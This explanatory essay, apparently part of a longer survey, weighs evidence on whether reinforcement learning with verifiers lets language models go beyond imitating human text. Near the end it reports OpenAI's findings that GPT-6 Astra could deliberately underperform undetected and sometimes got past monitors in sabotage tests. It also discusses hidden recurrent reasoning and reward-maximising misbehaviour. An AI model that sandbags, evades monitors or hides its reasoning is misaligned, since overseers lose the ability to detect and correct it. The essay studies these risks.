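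Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on about 7,500 problems for 20 passes. From the fifth pass to the twentieth, average pass@1 on two harder tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Stopping early would have avoided most of this loss with almost no reduction in pass@1.

Chen and colleagues also followed the test problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. The model solved some of them during training, but it stopped solving a larger number that it had solved before. Some of these changes are due to chance, since an unchanged model can fail a problem 256 times and then solve it. They obtained stronger evidence of gains beyond the base model by training only on problems where all eight attempts had failed. Pass@256 then rose above the base model's on difficult tests.

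Standard GRPO learns nothing from such problems. Chen and colleagues instead gave each failed attempt a reward of −1 without subtracting the group's average. Training made those attempts less likely and shifted probability to alternatives, some of which were correct. In this case, a verifier helped a model solve problems it had failed before, without supplying any correct solutions to them.

The full method makes eight attempts at each training problem. It gives a problem less weight as more of those attempts succeed, and drops it once the remaining benefit of training on it is negligible. The table compares this method with REINFORCE, a simple method that gives every problem the same weight.

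| Test | Base model: pass@1 | New method: pass@1 | Base model: pass@256 | REINFORCE: pass@256 | New method: pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 64.5 | 75.6 | 96.2 | 92.0 | 96.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 28.5 | 37.1 | 78.5 | 68.7 | 78.5 |
| MinervaMath | 24.4 | 37.1 | 80.9 | 72.4 | 81.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 7.4 | 9.9 | 53.3 | 50.0 | 63.3 |

The method improved single-attempt results and avoided the usual drop in pass@256. The evidence that the model could solve more problems than before is much weaker. On three of the tests, pass@256 was the same as the base model's or less than half a point higher, and the 10-point gain on AIME 2025 amounts to three problems out of 30.

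### Solutions from a teacher

Another way to handle problems that a model never solves is to show it how to begin. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried this with five Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each of three rounds had these steps:

1. The model makes 256 attempts at every training problem, and a program sorts the problems by how long the first success takes.
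2. A teacher model writes solutions to 20 of them, 10 that the model solves only after more than 32 attempts and 10 that lie just beyond its reach. The model learns to imitate these solutions.
3. The model trains by GRPO on problems near its current limit, along with enough easier ones to produce some rewards.

Averaged over the five models and three mathematics tests, pass@256 rose by 9.8 points, whereas it fell by 0.5 points with ordinary RLVR. The 9.8-point rise is the largest average gain in reach among the 2026 studies, and it required solutions to at most 60 problems.

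But the models first learned the new solutions by imitating a teacher, which supplied what their own search had not found. Cai and colleagues chose this design because a model that fails every attempt has no success to reinforce. Reinforcement learning then made the new methods more reliable and may have extended them to other problems. The result agrees with the finding by Yue and colleagues that distillation expands the range of problems a model can solve, and suggests that very little distillation may be enough. It does not show that the models could have learned these solutions with a verifier but no teacher.

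### Small models and short runs

All this evidence comes from fairly small open models. The largest had 32 billion parameters, compared with 671 billion for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and most had 8 billion or fewer. A larger base model might have more correct solutions for RLVR to select from, or might be better at combining familiar steps in new ways, so these results could change in either direction with size.

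Most of the models also belong to the Qwen family, whose mathematics scores can improve even with random rewards. Some of the gains on single attempts may therefore have little to do with reasoning. Chen and colleagues found that base models scored higher when the grading program accepted a correct answer anywhere in the response, so part of their apparent weakness came from how they presented their answers.

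Training was usually short. The longest run in the controlled experiments by Yue and colleagues lasted 450 steps, and Chen and colleagues used 140, whereas R1-Zero trained for 10,400. NVIDIA trained for much longer and made the strongest claim of new abilities, but it used a different starting model and different tasks, so it is hard to say how much the length contributed. Yue and colleagues leave open whether more training or more attempts per problem could take a model beyond its base model.

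The tests are mostly mathematics problems with short answers, which a model solves in a single response. Yue and colleagues suggest that models might learn more new behaviour if they could act, see the result and try again, as a programming agent does when it runs its code. An error message gives the model information during the attempt that was not in its training text, but none of these experiments measures what training with such feedback adds.

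None of the studies compares a leading commercial system with its own base model. Companies rarely release those base models, and making hundreds of attempts at each problem is very expensive when one attempt takes hours. Even with access and money, researchers would learn little from pass@k on such long tasks, because a base model would probably fail every attempt whether it lacked an essential idea or was only slightly too unreliable to complete a thousand ordinary steps.

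## Tests for having left imitation learning

Pass@k compares a trained model with its own starting model, so it reveals little when the starting model fails every attempt. One argument avoids such measurements and goes straight from the kind of data to an answer:

1. In verifier-grounded training, the verdict comes from outside human judgement.
2. The model learns from the verdict.
3. The model is therefore no longer merely imitating people.

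This describes AlphaZero well, but every step is weaker for language models.

An automatic verdict can contain human judgement. People write many of the answer keys and unit tests used in RLVR, and a test can enforce its author's habits, as the test that required alphabetical order did. Some automatic rewards measure resemblance to human work, such as the word-overlap score for news summaries. People also choose most of the tasks, which determines which skills the model practises, although it cannot make a wrong answer right.

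It is also hard to show that a model has learned from the verdicts. Qwen models improved at mathematics even when the rewards were random. In rejection sampling, the verdicts determine which attempts to keep, but the model then imitates everything in those attempts, including habits that the check did not cover.

The conclusion depends on the word "merely", since a single rewarded update would make it true of a model that had learned everything else from human text. The conclusion describes one stage of training, while the dispute is about the finished system. AlphaZero had no earlier stage, so this distinction doesn't affect it. Language models nearly always start from human text, and for them leaving imitation is a matter of degree.

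### Four tests

Four questions separate the issues that the argument runs together:

- **Source:** would the verdict on an attempt stay the same if people had written something different about the answer?
- **Removal:** would the method work without a starting model that had learned from human data?
- **Content:** how much of what the finished model knows and does came from verdicts?
- **Behaviour:** does the model depart from human practice and do better as a result?

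Both halves of the behaviour test matter. A model that writes random tokens departs from human practice but achieves nothing. A program that does long division as schools teach it is faster and more accurate than any person, but it uses an entirely human method.

| System | Source | Removal | Content | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Passes: the rules decide each game | Passes: it started from random weights | All of its play came from self-play, with game results and search | Passes: it found new strategies and played better than any person |
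| AlphaProof | Passes: Lean checks each proof | Untested: it first learned from human text and proofs | Unknown: human examples made up 10% of the main training mix | Partly passes: some proofs are very unlike human ones, but its olympiad result was at silver-medal level |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Mostly passes: it relied on stored answers and tests, which can contain people's mistakes | Untested: its base model had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens | Very little, if measured in bits | Partly passes: it mixed languages and beat the average human contestant |
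| Absolute Zero | Passes for answers: Python computes them | Untested, and likely to fail: random weights would produce almost no valid programs | Unknown | Not shown: its scores were close to those of models that trained on human-written questions |
| Student distilled from R1 | Fails: its loss measures resemblance to R1's text | Fails: R1 also began with human text | Nothing directly, but some through R1 | Not shown: it learned to copy R1 |

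Only AlphaZero passes all four tests. AlphaProof, R1-Zero and Absolute Zero do well on the test for the source of the verdict, but nobody has shown that their methods work without human data at the start. Using verifier-grounded data is therefore not enough to show that a system has left imitation learning.

Whether the student passes the test for content depends on how one traces an ability to its origin. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, considers a company that trains its model to imitate another company's published reasoning. If the other company's model learned an ability through reinforcement learning, he would credit reinforcement learning for that ability in the imitating model too, even though its company used only imitation. A student can therefore fail the test for source and still owe some of its ability to a verifier.

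### Experience and grounded rewards

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton focus on where the reward comes from. They object to rewards based on human prejudgement, in which an expert rates an action without seeing its consequences. Such a reward limits how good the model can become, because the model cannot benefit from a strategy that the expert undervalues. Silver and Sutton recommend grounded rewards, which measure consequences. A health assistant's reward, for example, could depend on a user's resting heart rate and sleep instead of an expert's opinion of its advice.

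People can still supply grounded rewards. Someone who eats a cake and reports that it tastes good has observed a result of the recipe, while a baker who approves the recipe after reading it has judged it without seeing the result. This is close to the distinction between verifier-grounded and generator-grounded data. The baker and the model may have learned the same false belief from the same cookbooks, but the taste of the cake does not depend on that belief.

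Silver and Sutton also give a historical version of the data processing inequality. A model that had learned only from human thought of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits in objects, and one from 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond each way of thinking by making predictions and running experiments. A model that only imitates people's reasoning has no comparable way to correct that reasoning.

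Silver and Sutton's examples of the new era are less clear-cut than their argument. They cite DeepSeek's reasoning models and AlphaProof, which they say began with about 100,000 human proofs and then generated 100 million more. These counts don't show how much AlphaProof learned from each source, and both systems needed human text to get started. Silver and Sutton say that human data gave AI a generality that programs like AlphaZero never had. They claim only that the transition to learning from experience "may have already started", not that language models have already left imitation behind.

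Their case does not extend to all synthetic data, because they expect an improving model to outgrow any fixed procedure for generating it. Sutton goes further, calling synthetic data "a big mistake" in Sequoia Capital's interview *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, where he appears with Khurram Javed, his co-founder at the company Oak Lab. Javed argues that somebody has to decide which data is good, and asks who would generate it if the engineers at the leading laboratories all went on holiday.

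Absolute Zero is a partial answer, because it can keep inventing and marking exercises without an engineer. But those exercises cover only what Python programs do. Sutton and Javed's "big world hypothesis" is that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator. Their example is a drone that navigates by echolocation. Synthetic data for it would leave out details such as the wear in its motors, which it could learn about only by flying.

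Sutton accepts that games and Lean are different, because there the program already has an exact model of what each action does. The objection therefore applies to expecting similar results where nobody can write such a model, not to AlphaZero or AlphaProof. He also says that AI has no examples of systems that learn a model of their world and then plan with it. MuZero is an apparent counterexample, because it learned its own model of each game and used it in search. Javed makes the narrower, safer claim that such systems have not planned with abstract concepts they discovered for themselves.

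Neither Sutton nor Javed requires a system to pass the removal test. Sutton says that prior knowledge and learning should be "friends", and Javed accepts any amount of pretraining. They complain that language models usually stop learning once people start to use them.

### Is the human start temporary?

Jesse Hoogland, who compared AlphaProof with AlphaZero, expects developers to eventually stop using human data to start training. AlphaGo began by imitating people, and AlphaGo Zero then played better without doing so. He thinks reasoning models are at the same stage as AlphaGo.

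A critic replied that human data does more than save time. It supplies patterns of reasoning that reinforcement learning can then build on, and without them the space of possible solutions may be too large to search. Some arithmetic supports the critic. If a model with random weights chose evenly among 100,000 tokens, it would write any particular answer of 20 tokens with probability

$$\left(\frac{1}{100{,}000}\right)^{20} = 10^{-100}$$

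Many answers may be correct, but far too few to make up for such odds. Go doesn't have this problem, because even a game between two random players produces a winner.

A language model would need a series of much easier tasks that led from random output to useful reasoning. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* found that practice on self-play data helped a model predict natural data it had never seen. This is some evidence that such training could transfer, but it is still far from a general model that learned without people. Hoogland's prediction therefore has a clear precedent in board games but little support so far in language.

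### Ord's estimate of information from reinforcement learning

Byrnes argued in July 2026 that imitation still accounts for most of what language models can do. He accepts that RLVR makes a large practical difference, but thinks people discussing it overlook how much more pretraining contributes. Part of his evidence is that companies still pay for new material to imitate, probably including experts' written reasoning. He also cites an experiment in which researchers randomly changed a base model's weights and took a vote among the altered copies. The vote was about as accurate as a model trained by RLVR. He warns that such experiments used open models that are now out of date.

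The philosopher Toby Ord estimates that an hour of reinforcement learning gives a model 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information to learn from than an hour of pretraining (*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025).

Identifying one token out of about 100,000 takes around 16 bits. A model that knows how common each token is needs about 11, and a well-trained model that has seen the preceding text needs about 3. Pretraining therefore offers roughly 3 bits for each token the model processes. In reinforcement learning with a pass or a fail, the model writes a complete attempt and receives at most 1 bit. If the attempt is 10,000 tokens long, the ratio is

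$$\frac{3 \text{ bits per token}}{1 \text{ bit per } 10{,}000 \text{ tokens}} = 30{,}000$$

Ord suggests that a single attempt at a task that takes a person an hour or more could use a million tokens. The ratio would then be about 3 million.

The same method gives an even more lopsided result for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Its 14.8 trillion pretraining tokens contained about 44 trillion bits, at 3 bits each. Its 5.3 million rollouts provided at most 5.3 million bits about which answers were correct, or about one bit for every 8 million from pretraining.

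Ord points out that these figures are upper limits and that a model may learn much less than either method offers. A reward for partial success could carry more than one bit. Much of the information in pretraining also has little value, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment on a website.

The number of verdicts a learner receives is a poor guide to how much it can learn. AlphaGo Zero got slightly fewer bits from its game results than R1-Zero got from its verdicts, but those results and its search were enough for it to beat the program that had defeated Lee Sedol. As in the work on epiplexity, a learner can gain a lot of structure from computation even when few bits come from outside.

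### From bits to a share of the model

Byrnes calculates that RLVR would supply about 0.01% of the information in the finished model if half of the computing time went to RLVR and an hour of it conveyed about a ten-thousandth as much information as an hour of pretraining. The figure is illustrative, because he does not know how companies divide their computing time. He mentions a guess of 20% for RLVR.

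He also suggested that RLVR would cause about 0.01% of the change in the weights, unless the two stages used very different learning rates. A critic objected that this does not follow, because how far the weights move is not a measure of the information in the verdict. When an attempt succeeds, training raises the probability of every token in it, so one bit can move the weights through thousands of separate contributions.

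Byrnes offers a further measure, which he calls bits of selection. If training raises the chance of completing a task from $p_0$ to $p_1$, it has contributed

$$\log_2 \frac{p_1}{p_0} \text{ bits}$$

In his made-up example, a random model succeeds with probability $10^{-100}$, a base model succeeds 0.1% of the time and an RLVR-trained model succeeds 90% of the time. Pretraining therefore contributes 322 bits and RLVR contributes 10.

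RLVR contributes more when a task has many steps. In the 20-step puzzle from the discussion of base models, it raised the chance of success from $10^{-20}$ to 36%, a gain of 65 bits. Byrnes replies that a random model would do even worse on long tasks, so pretraining would still contribute most of the total. He is right, but most of those bits come from learning to write readable text at all. A base model that wrote fluent proofs but got only one in 10 billion right would already have 299 of the 322 bits in his example. The measure shows that language models depend heavily on human text, but it does not show where their skill at mathematics comes from.

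### Why a few bits can change so much

Reinforcement learning can noticeably improve a language model in as few as ten training steps, which seems impossible if it provides as little information as Ord's reasoning implies. This puzzled Beren Millidge, an AI researcher who had at first accepted that reasoning. He published an explanation two days after Byrnes's argument appeared.

Most of what a model learns from next-token prediction in pretraining is irrelevant to any particular task, so the updates that would help with that task are mixed with far more that help with something else. A pass or fail result concerns only the task, so the few bits it provides are all useful. In Millidge's account, reinforcement learning moves the model a short distance from its starting point, but very precisely.

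Millidge supports his account partly by comparing reinforcement learning with fine-tuning a model on its own successful attempts, using the imitation loss. This fine-tuning gives the model a signal on every token, yet it usually improves the model less than reinforcement learning does. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because this kind of fine-tuning discards failed attempts, while GRPO also learns from them. He presents the account as speculative.

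Millidge's argument also explains why language models need to start by imitating human text. A few bits of relevant feedback are enough if the base model already succeeds occasionally, but they cannot teach a language from nothing. Earlier programs that learned video games from scratch needed enormous amounts of play to become good at even simple ones. Developers therefore often train a language model to imitate text resembling the tasks just before reinforcement learning. Millidge agrees with Byrnes about how much information reinforcement learning provides, but explains why that amount is a poor guide to its effect.

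Critics of Byrnes make a similar point about which information matters. Most facts about the world, such as what a bakery is known for, have little effect on how a model reasons or what it tries to achieve. A complete reinforcement learning algorithm fits into a few hundred lines of code, so a small amount of information about goals and strategy could matter more than many facts. In the extreme case, changing a single bit can make a chess program play to lose by picking the move it rates lowest instead of the one it rates highest.

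Byrnes replies that goals can come from human text too. A base model may continue "I'm cold" with a plan to put on a coat, and if it can use tools, such continuations can become actions.

How companies divide their computing time is another clue to how much reinforcement learning contributes. If it contributed almost nothing, they would have little reason to give it a large share. But the value of more pretraining also falls with scale. One critic's rough formula implies that ten times more computation removes only about 11% of the loss that a model could still eliminate. A company may therefore gain more from a little information about tasks it cares about than from much more information about text in general. This is compatible with Byrnes's claim about quantity, but it doesn't establish how important pretraining and reinforcement learning each are.

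### Readable reasoning

Byrnes finds further evidence in the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. Because the reward in RLVR usually depends only on the answer, he expects long training to make this reasoning more efficient and less readable. Current models sometimes write strange passages, but their reasoning is still much closer to English than to random tokens. He infers that reinforcement learning has changed them far less than imitation has.

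Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, argues in the opposite direction, from imitation to readability. He expects language models' reasoning to stay readable for a while, unless training methods change, because the models get most of their ability from imitation. Both arguments rely on the same link between imitation and readability, so they aren't independent evidence for it.

That link has weaknesses. Some developers deliberately keep the working readable. DeepSeek rewarded R1 for staying in one language, and a KL penalty has a similar effect. A reward that ignores readability also does not consistently push the model towards unreadable working because, as with random rewards, training does not systematically favour features unrelated to success. Readable working may show only that unreadable working has not been much more successful.

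Familiar words can also express unfamiliar thinking. One critic of Byrnes compares language models to mathematicians, who may reach an insight through images and vague associations but write it down in ordinary terms. The written reasoning may also play little part in producing the answer, as Yu and colleagues found on many short puzzles.

Byrnes accepts that a model could acquire some new ways of thinking while its text stays readable, but he thinks a complete transformation would make the text hard to follow. A teenager who has just started number theory could not follow the notes she will write decades later as a leading mathematician, even the parts written in words. On this view, a base model changes much less in becoming a reasoning model than she does over those decades.

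GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, complicates the evidence. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor through its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes there and is less likely to include incriminating information. In tests that pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected and sometimes got past OpenAI's monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hid reasoning in seemingly unrelated text.

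This does not show that Astra's reasoning has become less human, since a person hiding a plan can write readable sentences that leave it out. The most worrying results also come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so they show what it can do more than what it usually does.

A change in readability can also come from a model's architecture rather than from reinforcement learning. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model* (Kahn, 2026) describes recurrent depth, a design OpenAI used in part of Astra. It passes information through the same block of the network several times without writing any text in between. Some of the reasoning therefore never appears in words, whatever data the model trained on. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and his colleagues say they limited the design so that Astra's reasoning stays legible.

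A critic of Byrnes thinks that more reinforcement learning could encourage designs that reason in hidden loops. Standard networks can process all the tokens of an existing text at once, which makes pretraining efficient, and designs with hidden loops lose some of that advantage. During reinforcement learning, however, the model has to generate its attempts one token at a time anyway. As that stage takes up more of the training budget, developers have less reason to avoid hidden reasoning, even if most of the model's knowledge still comes from human text.

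### OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts

Solving problems that no person has solved is better evidence of departure from human practice than unusual wording. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. According to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the manuscripts came from an evaluation in which the model attempted roughly 4,000 problems.

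Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a proof in Lean. The others depend on human readers. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* attributes the withdrawals to a sign error in one argument that also affected two related papers, and adds that OpenAI revised 14 more. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but worries about those without a Lean proof.

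Even a valid Lean proof may not confirm the written paper. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge examined an earlier OpenAI result on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that the team found the Lean proof did not match the argument in the paper. Hansen still thinks the code accurately represents a solution. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

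If Lean accepts a model's proof and experts agree that the formal statement matches an open problem, the model has done something that no person had published. This is strong evidence for the "do better" half of the behaviour test, but weaker evidence that the model has departed from human methods, because a model can solve an open problem by combining known techniques in a new way.

Byrnes thinks this is what has happened so far. He is thinking mainly of the disproof of Erdős's conjecture about distances between points, which OpenAI announced in May 2026. Mathematicians with the right background could quickly understand it using concepts they already had. AlphaZero, by contrast, rebuilt and surpassed centuries of human knowledge about its games. A critic replied that human mathematicians also usually advance by small changes to familiar ideas, so by this standard most of their discoveries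 would not count as departures either. The May result may also lead further than its methods suggest. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that the result has already inspired other work.

Some of the October papers are very hard to read. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) quotes a mathematician who found a paper on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. The difficulty could come from new ideas or from bad writing, so until mathematicians have worked through more of the proofs, it is not by itself evidence of a new kind of mathematics.

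### What undisclosed training hides

A Lean proof shows that a result is correct, but not how the model learned to find it. The model could produce the same proof whether it trained on verdicts from Lean, another model's judgements or solutions by human experts. OpenAI has not named the model or published its prompts, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

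Earlier statements reveal little more. In September, OpenAI said that an internal model had solved more than 100 open problems in less than a month of training, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*, but it did not describe the method. In the training section of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI says that Astra was trained on diverse datasets and that its reasoning models learn to reason through reinforcement learning, but it doesn't give the proportions of human text, synthetic data and rewarded attempts.

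Outsiders therefore cannot apply the content test to either model. They also cannot tell whether the base model would have found the same proofs with enough attempts and a proof checker to select the successes. This is a real possibility because OpenAI's evaluation included 4,000 problems, and Lean can identify rare successes even if the model has learned nothing from it. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve, which could show whether its successes cluster in areas where people had already developed most of the necessary techniques.

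Human help during training may also leave no visible trace. One critic of Byrnes believes that companies pay experts to correct a model until it solves a problem, then remove the corrections and train it on the rest, so that the finished solution would appear to be the model's own. In a similar dispute over the Navier–Stokes result, two mathematicians who had been working on the problem, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, allege that OpenAI accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this. Without a record of what the model had seen, readers cannot tell from its output how much of the argument was new.

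### Whether human habits last under more reinforcement learning

Byrnes asks how much a model imitates mainly because of alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what people want. He expects a system that gets its abilities from reinforcement learning to pursue a high reward by any available means, because training strengthens whatever earns reward. A system that imitates people should instead show roughly the range of human behaviour.

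That range includes bad behaviour. Byrnes believes Microsoft's 2023 Bing chatbot had no reinforcement learning. It was badly misaligned, but he thinks its outbursts were more like those of a disturbed person than those of a program maximising a score. He thinks current models sometimes act like ruthless maximisers but mostly don't, which fits his claim that they learned mainly by imitation and partly by reinforcement learning.

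He expects more RLVR to dilute the decency that models take from human text, though some training methods may reduce the damage. The trend worries him because he thinks RLVR's contribution is still small. If a small amount already produces ruthless behaviour at times, a larger amount could produce much more.

Critics are less reassured than Byrnes is by today's reliance on human text. One points out that nobody knows how quickly reinforcement learning would dilute good habits, and Byrnes agrees that he cannot derive a limit from theory. The same critic says a model could become a ruthless maximiser with a few human mannerisms left over, or it could remain broadly human but acquire some ruthless instincts. A measure such as 0.01% of the information does not distinguish between these outcomes.

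Human text also includes the writings of cruel people and stories about minds meant to seem alien. Reinforcement learning could combine and exaggerate such material to earn reward, so a model could stay close to its human sources and still behave as hardly any person would. Another view is that later training mostly selects a character the model already learned from text. If so, the result depends on which character the rewards favour, and the character may change much less than the model's abilities do.

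We can't yet tell from released models which of these views is right. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, OpenAI found that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This shows that a more capable model doesn't have to behave worse. But OpenAI had changed both the pretraining data and the grading of rewarded attempts, and it has not published how much reinforcement learning either model received. The improvement could have come from better human text, better rewards or both.
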